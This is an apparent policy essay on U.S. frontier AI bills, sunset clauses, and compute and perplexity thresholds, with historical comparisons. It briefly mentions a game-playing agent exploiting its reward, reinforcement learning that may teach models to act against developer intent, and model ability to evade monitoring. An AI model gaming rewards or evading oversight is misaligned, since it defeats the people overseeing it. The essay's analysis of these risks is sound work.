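
The sponsors' explanation was also mainly about the ban. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the ban's expiry would force Congress to stay engaged as courts decided cases and the technology changed. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, likewise said it would keep Congress engaged, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). That is a good reason for a temporary ban, but letting only the ban expire would have brought Congress back without also ending the companies'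 duties.

Trahan's office also overstated officials' power to revise the law. It said the Secretary of Commerce could update "key statutory definitions" by regulation. Under the draft, the Secretary can set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model. But only Congress can change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", though the center's director can recommend changes.

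### How much would happen in three years

If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first licensed auditors. The whole system would have ended on January 1, 2030, so the main duties could have been in force for as little as two years.

Starting in 2028, the center's director would report to Congress by January 1 each year on incidents, audits and any gaps in the law. The first report would be due before most of the audits had begun, and the third on the day the law expired. Congress would therefore have only one report covering a year of audits, the one due in January 2029, when deciding whether to renew the law.

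Even the start date for audits looks optimistic. The Secretary would have 60 days to set up the center and another three months to appoint its director. That could leave the director about seven months to write the licensing rules, examine the applicants and approve enough auditors for every large developer.

The ban on state laws has no such delay. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the draft would "federalize". States would apparently have to stop enforcing their rules on development as soon as the president signed the bill, although developers could wait up to a year to publish a federal framework. That could leave a gap in the requirements at the start of the law as well as at the end. The gap would do limited harm if companies left up the frameworks they had already published, but no state could require them to do so during that time.

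### Cato's objection

On the day they released the draft, Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the framework had to be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". Yet if Congress had passed the draft in early 2027, it would have come up for renewal under a new president and a different Congress.

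The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked much of the bill, which it expected to give companies clearer rules than ad hoc decisions like the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But it thought perhaps the draft's greatest flaw was that most of the new governance structure would wind down after three years, leaving it to "the whims of volatile political winds".

Cato doesn't want the bill to expire, though many people who want to protect innovation favor expiry dates. Cato is comparing the bill with improvised decisions by officials, and companies may prefer a modest law that lasts to that uncertainty.

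Cato's objection is strongest for the parts of the system that take years to build, such as the center's staff and a market of competent auditors. The draft would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, but that protection is in one of the expiring sections. An auditor sued in 2031 over work it did in 2029 couldn't be sure of that protection, which is a reason not to enter the business. The objection is weaker for safety frameworks, which a company could publish again within weeks.

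The sponsors chose a longer term elsewhere in the same draft, which would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035. According to Cato, a requirement to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models would last only three years.

Other critics cared more about what the draft did than how long it lasted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the three-year ban on state laws had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The end date hadn't been enough to reassure the ban's opponents. A commission of House Democrats found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House, on the other side, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).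 ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted the draft would pass the House.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the end dates

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier AI part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

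The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) has no end date in its sections on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists none for the new bill's ban on state laws either. That ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have blocked any state law specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. The new ban would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

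The sponsors didn't explain why they removed the dates. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that comments from researchers, experts and civil society had led to a better bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

| | Ball's draft (2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
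|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Permanent | End after three years | No end date |
| Outside audits | Not required | End after three years | No end date |
| Ban on state laws | Ends after three years | Ends after three years | No end date in the official summary |
| New federal AI office | None | Ends after three years | No end date in the official summary |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Permanent | None in the official summary |
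| Who can change the coverage thresholds | Congress | Congress | Commerce Department can raise them; only Congress can lower them |
| If Congress does nothing for three years | States can regulate again, and federal duties continue | Federal duties end, and states can regulate again | Federal duties and the ban both continue |

The bill delegates updates to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of setting end dates. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Every two years, the official would also review the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers.

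The Under Secretary could only raise those thresholds. If most models above 10^26 operations proved harmless, the Under Secretary could exempt their developers by raising the figure. But if somebody found a way to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the figure to include it. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

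The bill also has something close to a sunrise clause. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. This requirement would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organization able to take on a client, or later for a company that grew to meet those thresholds.

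This avoids the June draft's problem of requiring licensed auditors who might not exist yet, but it also means the duty might never begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but officials who disliked the idea could work slowly or reject every applicant. Opponents of these assessments could simply wait for the June draft to expire, while under the FRONTIER Act they would need an ally in the Commerce Department. A simpler yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework doesn't depend on a license and would start sooner.

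### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does set end dates for individual emergency orders. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding.

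The two orders together could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. It could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

This kind of expiry is much less likely to cause a dangerous lapse than a sunset on a statute. If the danger remains on day 90, one official can renew the order without waiting for both houses of Congress. The order also covers a particular model and a stated risk, so the official has something definite to check before renewing it. The weak point is again the official, who might be unwilling to act or renew out of habit.

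The official summary gives no end date for the power to issue orders. That power would be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which partly answers Cato's complaint about improvised decisions. Officials could perhaps still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as export policy.

### Who would need a new law

As an expiry date approaches, the side that would be happier if Congress did nothing has the stronger bargaining position. Under Ball's draft, that would be supporters of more regulation, because the federal duties would continue and the states could legislate again. Companies would need a new law to keep the states out, and supporters of regulation could ask for stronger federal duties in exchange. This advantage would shrink if extensions became routine, as they have for some earlier federal freezes.

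The Great American AI Act is harder to judge because both sides would lose something on the same day. Companies would lose their protection from state laws, which would presumably apply again because preemption blocks the enforcement of a state law but doesn't repeal it. Safety advocates would lose the federal audits, which include an assessment that state laws don't require, of whether a company's precautions were good enough.

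The companies' position would depend on what they expected the states to do. If they expected only SB 53 and close copies of it, they could let the federal law expire without much worry, because they already know how to comply with those laws. If California and New York were preparing much tougher laws, companies would badly want the ban renewed and might accept stronger federal duties to get it. Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny, in which case the shared expiry date would favor safety advocates.

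Although the disclosure duties, the audits and the ban expire on the same date, each has its own sunset clause, so Congress could renew the ban alone. Federal law would then no longer require frameworks or audits, and states couldn't require them either. The sponsors could have prevented this with one sentence making the ban last only as long as the duties.

The FRONTIER Act has no such date to bargain over. Companies would keep their protection from the state laws it covers, so they would have little reason to support stronger federal duties later. Bullock's fear of locking in a weak framework therefore applies more strongly to this bill than to the June draft. Safety advocates would at least keep the duties they had won unless a later Congress repealed them.

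An expiry date would be less dangerous in a federal law that left state laws in place, because the state laws would still apply after the federal rules ended. It would also give safety advocates less bargaining power, because companies would not be at risk of losing a ban on state laws when the federal law expired.

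## How precise and broad legal definitions have aged

The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws all set compute thresholds that don't expire. Whether that is a problem depends on how fast such definitions stop fitting the technology and who gets hurt in the meantime.

Supporters of narrow drafting generally expect a precise law to cover fewer products as technology changes, with little harm done before legislators replace it. They expect a broad law to do more damage because it will cover people its drafters never considered. The history of American laws on chips, music and email only partly supports these expectations.

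### Chips, tape recorders and old emails

In the early 1980s a company could copy a rival's computer chip, for a small fraction of what the design had cost, by stripping away and photographing each layer, and then sell the copies. Copyright law didn't clearly protect a chip's layout, so Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. It gave ten years of protection to "mask works", the patterns that manufacturers use to build a chip's layers.

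That kind of copying soon became unattractive. Chips gained more layers and much smaller features, and a copied layout might not work in another company's factory. Chip designers could also rely on patents, trade secrets and contracts. The act remains law, but courts have decided only a handful of cases under it in four decades.

The mismatch has lasted for most of the act's life and has harmed almost nobody, so the act is a good example of a precise law going out of date safely. But it was safe because the danger it addressed had also faded, and because chip designers had other legal protection.

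The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was out of date within about six years. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI, Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become a standard household appliance. The act let people copy music at home, but the price of digital recording equipment had to include a royalty for the music industry. It defined the covered devices and recordings in great detail. One definition excluded music stored on any object that also held computer programs, which left out ordinary hard drives.

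Most households never bought a digital tape recorder. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that copied MP3 files from a computer, and the record companies sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Audio Home Recording Act didn't apply, because the Rio copied music from a hard drive. The judges noted that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any device could escape it by passing the music through a computer first. In 2020 another appeals court still applied the same definition and held that the makers of car stereos that copied CDs onto a hard drive owed no royalties.

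Record companies and musicians collected no royalties under the act on the Rio or the iPod, which benefited buyers and makers of MP3 players. The music industry had lawyers, lobbyists and a clear financial interest, but it didn't get the definition changed. People at risk from an AI model that falls outside a legal definition are much less organized, and most of them won't know they are at risk.

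The Stored Communications Act, part of the 1986 surveillance law that Ohm discusses, contains a precise cutoff that aged badly. Investigators needed a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but for older messages they could use a subpoena or a court order, which are easier to get. This made some sense in 1986, when storage was expensive and a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. After Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, many people began to keep years of private email online, and the rule let investigators read most of a typical mailbox without a warrant.

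Steven Warshak ran a company selling herbal supplements. Federal investigators obtained about 27,000 of his emails without a warrant. In 2010 an appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, but it let prosecutors keep the evidence because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. Major email providers then began to insist on warrants. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to end the 180-day rule, but the bill died in the Senate.

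This law gave the government more power as it aged, even though its wording stayed the same. The mismatch was worst for about six years, until a court stepped in. The court could do so only because of the Fourth Amendment, and no comparable background rule applies to AI developers.

### Broad wording that lasted, and some that didn't

In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a player-piano roll wasn't a copy of the music on it, because people couldn't read it. Congress wanted to avoid distinctions like that when it wrote the 1976 Copyright Act. The act protects original works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", whether people perceive them directly or with the help of a machine.

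That phrase has aged well. It covered songs on CDs, films on DVDs and pages on the web without an amendment. The act's rules on what other people may do with a work held up less well, as did the rules attached to the broad definition in New Mexico's AI bill. Film studios sued Sony over its home video recorder in 1976, and the Supreme Court didn't rule for Sony until 1984, by five votes to four. Congress also had to keep adding rules for new technologies, such as those in the Audio Home Recording Act.

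The broad wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did serious damage. Congress made it a crime to obtain information by using a computer "without authorization" or beyond the user's authorization. According to the study, a literal reading makes criminals of people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work against company policy. Courts eventually adopted narrower readings, but only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer rules. The fear that broad laws fail badly is justified when the penalty is prison, but a duty to publish a safety framework would do much less harm if it covered the wrong company.

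Nevada made a similar mistake in 2011 in the country's first law on driverless cars. The law defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that this technically covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Nevada had to repeal the law and pass a more detailed one to avoid effectively banning most new models.

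Nevada's mistake was embarrassing but easy to find, because it affected every major carmaker. A law that covers too much gives many people a reason to complain. I worry more about definitions that are too narrow, at least where the duties are light, because they mainly benefit the companies they miss, which have little reason to complain.

Broad wording can also keep a law useful when its drafters wrongly predict how technology will develop. In 1998 Congress banned technology for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said they had aimed it at "black boxes", physical devices like the ones people used to unscramble cable television. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the software because the text covered any "technology" or "service". The study counts this as a drafting failure because it created an unforeseen conflict with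 free speech. But a law limited to physical boxes would have missed most of the piracy that Congress wanted to stop.

### Europe's first draft

The European Commission tried to write a lasting definition in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The draft defined AI as software that used any of a long list of techniques, from machine learning to statistics, to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. The rules for a system depended mainly on its intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would be high-risk, for example, while a spam filter wouldn't be.

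OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. It easily met the definition of AI, but the duties didn't fit it because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Wang and colleagues describe other problems with applying rules written for single-task systems to general-purpose models. Nobody can test such a model reliably without knowing what people will use it for. Several companies may also build, adapt and sell the same model, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

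European governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022 the Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk duties to them. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate rules for foundation models. The two sides agreed in December 2023 on a new chapter for general-purpose models, including the 10^25 threshold. The chapter's duties began more than four years after the first draft.

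The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act let the Commission add techniques to the definition of AI and expand the list of high-risk uses, but these updates would not have been enough, because the problem lay in the structure of the law. Advocates of broad rules that agencies keep current should take this seriously, because the draft was close to what they recommend.

The mistake was also fairly easy to fix, because the draft wasn't yet law and legislators could rewrite it before any company had spent money complying with it. If they had passed it in early 2022, Europe would have needed a new act to add the missing chapter, and until then the law's main duties would have depended on how people used each model. Legislators repaired the broad text by adding a precise part, and the 10^25 threshold in that part is now aging too.

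### When a legal proxy stops working

A speed limit, Dickinson's example of a rule, is also a proxy. Speed is easy to measure and stands in for the real purpose, which is safe driving. A limit of 55 miles an hour is imperfect from the start, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but it works well enough.

The Institute for Law & AI's study uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases in which a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing ahead of the other boats. The agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus points while crashing into other boats and catching fire. People can similarly satisfy the wording of a misspecified law without doing what legislators wanted. Such a law may also restrict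 people whose conduct was never a problem.

American export controls on supercomputers show how this can happen gradually. In the 1990s the government restricted sales of powerful computers to countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 the threshold was 195 MTOPS. Computers improved so quickly that officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. They raised it three more times in 2000, to 85,000, about 436 times the 1991 figure.

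By then the main problem was clustering. In the late 1990s people had learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone who could buy enough small machines could get around the controls, whatever the threshold. The government nevertheless kept using MTOPS until 2006. By the study's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years. During that time they restricted American computer makers' sales while adding little to the country's security.

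This history is a warning for anyone who expects an agency to keep AI thresholds current. Officials raised the number six times in nine years but took much longer to replace the measure itself. No increase could have dealt with clusters, yet an increase is the only change the FRONTIER Act would let an official make to its thresholds.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because export controls could block a sale, whereas the state AI laws mostly require disclosure. A threshold that covers too many AI companies therefore does less harm than one that covers too many exports, but a threshold that covers too few could do more harm if a missed model turned out to be very dangerous.

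The study recommends frequent reviews, fast updates and a clear statement of each rule's purpose. A purpose statement can help a court interpret a vague term such as "frontier", but no judge would treat 9 × 10^25 operations as more than 10^26. Updates are more promising, but even a determined agency can take a year to close a loophole. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia sold modified chips there that complied with the rule. The department restricted those too in October 2023, with less than a week's notice.

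### How compute thresholds are aging

Training compute became the usual proxy for dangerous capability because developers can estimate it before training begins and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. It estimated that only a few exceeded 10^26, including xAI's Grok 3. These counts are old for such a fast-moving field, and they depend on outside estimates because companies rarely publish their compute figures.

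Those estimates can be badly wrong. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had been far higher, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). On LessWrong, backslashN noted that McCandlish's figure included training after pretraining, and called it really bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

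The state laws also count that later training, so these Claude models apparently fall outside the laws' definition of a frontier model. If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would still be a large frontier developer and need a safety framework. But California's transparency and incident reports cover frontier models, so Anthropic could apparently release one of the smaller models without a report, even if it was among the most capable in the world.

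SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when this became known. Its definition had already missed some of the models it was presumably written to cover, and outsiders learned this only because the company told them. The definition therefore does poorly on external verifiability, one of the criteria for California's yearly review. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the advisory yearly review.

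Compute thresholds miss capable models partly because training methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that each year, developers need about one-sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations could be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. The computation required would fall below even the European threshold after about 15 months. At the slower rate the Reason Foundation cites, the same drop would take more than four years.

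Researchers disagree about which estimate is right, and legislators would need to know in order to choose a renewal date. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests a much faster rate for developers catching up with existing models. A commenter objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

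A compute threshold can also cover too many models. A company with poor training methods can cross it with a model that is no more dangerous than a rival's smaller one. As hardware gets cheaper, companies with ordinary models will eventually be able to afford 10^26 operations too. According to the Institute for Law & AI's study, the price of training a simple system to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

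Distillation is another way to get a capable model below the threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers and worked solutions, then trains a much smaller model to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its R1 model, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The smaller model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

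A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Alibaba had trained the original Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's extra training added very little. The distilled model was well under both the European and the American thresholds, although it had learned from a larger and more expensive model. It is unclear under the state laws whether a developer must also count the computation that produced the examples used to train the distilled model.

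Thresholds on training compute also miss the computation a model uses while answering, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out about o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models such as o1.

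### A limit based on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models instead by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone. He proposed this as an industry standard, but a legislature could adopt the same kind of limit.

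A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. If the model gave each correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, which is the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

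Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). The prediction is based on OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which the company tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

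Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a legal trigger. If a developer finds a better way to pretrain models, it can reach the same loss with less computation, but the model still reaches the perplexity limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

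Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward it for good results. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit of 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

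Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at roughly GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the same limit would have become much more restrictive in 2026.

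Kaplan also argues that a company could manipulate the measure at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to detect.

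Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

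Even comparing two companies' scores is difficult. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other's into 20, the losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test.

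Neither training compute nor perplexity keeps up with every way of improving a model.

| What changes | Training-compute threshold | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining becomes more efficient | Misses more capable models | Still covers them |
| Developers use more reinforcement learning | Counts the operations, but the total may stay too low | Misses the improvement |
| A small model imitates a large one after pretraining | May miss the small model | Misses the improvement |
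| Models compute for longer on each answer | Misses the improvement | Misses the improvement |
| Developers stop training models to predict the next token | Still applies | May have no comparable score |

The last row matters most for a statute. Larsen and colleagues ask what would happen if a company trained its models to fill in missing words or to predict several tokens at once. A perplexity limit depends on how developers train language models today, much as the audio act depended on how people copied music in 1992.

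Faisal reports that Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Several measures would be harder for a company to manipulate than one, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. Amending a voluntary standard is much easier than amending a statute. Kaplan published these objections twelve days after Pachocki's proposal, while the American government took nearly seven years to give up on MTOPS.

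## Whether expiry dates lead to better laws

The export controls on supercomputers rested on the Export Administration Act, which had an expiry date. The act lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers while Congress failed to agree on a replacement. The expiry date didn't stop officials from using the MTOPS performance measure long after it had stopped working.

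Advocates of expiring AI laws expect a forced second vote to produce a better law. Scholars have argued for decades about whether it does, mostly in relation to taxes, finance and state agencies, but the evidence is limited.

### Why a second vote might help

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, compares an expiring law to venture capital. Investors fund a startup in rounds so they can stop if the early results are bad. Similarly, legislators who pass a five-year law can decide whether to renew it in year five, when they should know more.

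Expiry dates help most when a rule depends on a factual question that later evidence will answer, such as whether the most dangerous models are the ones trained with more than 10^26 operations. They help less with a question like how much companies should have to spend to make a disaster slightly less likely, which more data won't settle because it is partly about values.

Gersen also expects expiry dates to give lobbyists more reason to be honest, because they will have to face the same legislators again. That suits frontier AI well, since a few companies know far more about their models than any legislature does, and those companies would be back at every renewal. Gersen's other expected benefit is that Congress can respond to a scare without committing itself permanently, which helps because people tend to overestimate dangers they have just noticed. But Gersen accepts that people can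 also underestimate a danger until something goes wrong. Congress may then get the law about right while alarmed and make a mistake when it votes more calmly five years later.

This assumes that legislators look at the evidence, and Gersen warns that they may give temporary laws less thought because they are temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first law has a 40 percent chance of being badly designed, and that a careful review would fix three-quarters of bad designs. Careful review at every renewal would cut the chance of a bad law to 10 percent, but careful review at only one renewal in three would cut it only to 30 percent. If the first law was well designed, the second vote gains nothing and gives opponents a chance to end it.

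Alexander Hamilton made an early version of the argument when defending the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He said the limit would make Congress "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot". Congress has approved the money ever since, and the votes have given it regular control over the army's size, but hardly anyone uses them to ask whether the country should have an army.

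The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who published a book on the subject in 2014, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. A law with a sunset clause can apply to everyone until it expires. An experimental law applies for a limited time to a limited group, such as one region or a sample of companies, so that evaluators can compare that group with everyone else.

Most proposals for expiring AI laws include no way to compare outcomes with and without the law. If no AI catastrophe happens during a five-year law, nobody will be able to tell whether the law prevented one. The closest thing to an experiment is the difference between states, since Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 and California doesn't. But the same few companies operate in both states, so there won't be unaudited developers to compare with the audited ones.

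### Sarbanes-Oxley as a test

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act makes public companies report on their internal controls, the procedures meant to stop employees from stealing money or falsifying the books. Larger companies also need an auditor to vouch for those reports.

Romano, a law professor at Yale, calls the act a legislative failure in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. Romano argues that Congress mostly writes financial law during a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It adopts proposals that campaigners had already prepared, then leaves the law unchanged for years. Congress took decades to repeal the rule separating commercial from investment banking, and eleven years to make fairly small revisions to a 1977 law on accounting and foreign bribery.

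Romano would have such laws expire after five or six years but doesn't expect the date alone to achieve much. Under Romano's proposal, the law would also state the criteria for judging it, and a panel of independent experts with its own budget would recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the committees in Congress ignored the recommendation, it would go to a floor vote automatically. The Great American AI Act had a weaker arrangement, relying on yearly reports from the new center's own director.

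Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, disagrees with Romano about who benefits from delay. Investors are scattered and poorly organized, while banks have money and lobbyists. A crisis briefly lets reformers win, but then officials soften the rules, enforcement weakens and Congress starts to cut back the law. A sunset clause would therefore schedule the second vote for a time when the industry had regained its influence. Coffee accepts that laws passed in a crisis often have flaws but thinks legislators and regulators usually fix them quickly.

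Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers regularly lobby on financial law, and that a public review in Congress is harder for one industry to control than an agency's rulemaking. That is a fair answer about investors, but it is less convincing for AI, because the people a future AI disaster would harm don't know that it would harm them, and the groups lobbying for them have far less money than AI companies.

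Romano and Coates both cite the audits of internal controls, which turned out to be expensive. In 2007 the accounting regulator issued a new standard that let companies and auditors use cheaper methods. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025) told Congress that inflation-adjusted costs had begun to fall before the change and fell further after it. Romano points out that regulators acted partly under pressure from Congress, and that the smallest companies got their exemption only through a new statute, eight years after the act.

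With a five-year sunset clause, the act would have expired in 2007, the year the regulator fixed the main problem anyway. The clause might have brought the small-company exemption three years sooner, but Congress would have had to put the whole act at risk to get it.

Coates's evidence also shows why legislators can misjudge a law if they vote on renewing it early. Companies spent most heavily when the controls were new. The number of companies correcting their published accounts rose at first, because auditors were finding more errors, and fell later as the accounts improved. Legislators who voted after two years would have seen high costs and what looked like worse accounting. Reports of AI incidents could follow the same pattern, rising at first because companies had started to look for problems.

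*Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) restates the case for expiry dates by contrasting fixed laws with financial markets that keep innovating. The contrast is at least as strong in AI. But a law doesn't have to expire to adapt if an agency can change the details, as the accounting regulator did.

### Lobbying for the same law again

An expiring law is worth less than a permanent one to whoever benefits from it. Gersen shows this with a sum. Suppose a law is worth v dollars a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). If v is $10 million and δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth $100 million, while a three-year law is worth $27.1 million ($10 million + $9 million + $8.1 million).

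The industry should therefore be willing to spend less on lobbying for the temporary law. But legislators can ask for its support again three years later, and Gersen notes that a series of short deals might bring them more in total than one long deal.

The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions don't usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that legislatures should generally prefer lasting laws. Repeated expiry gives legislators a regular occasion to seek campaign money from companies that need a renewal, and gives lobbyists a reason to keep charging those companies fees. The federal tax credit for research fits this account. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent only in 2015, after 34 years of lobbying for a policy that both parties supported.

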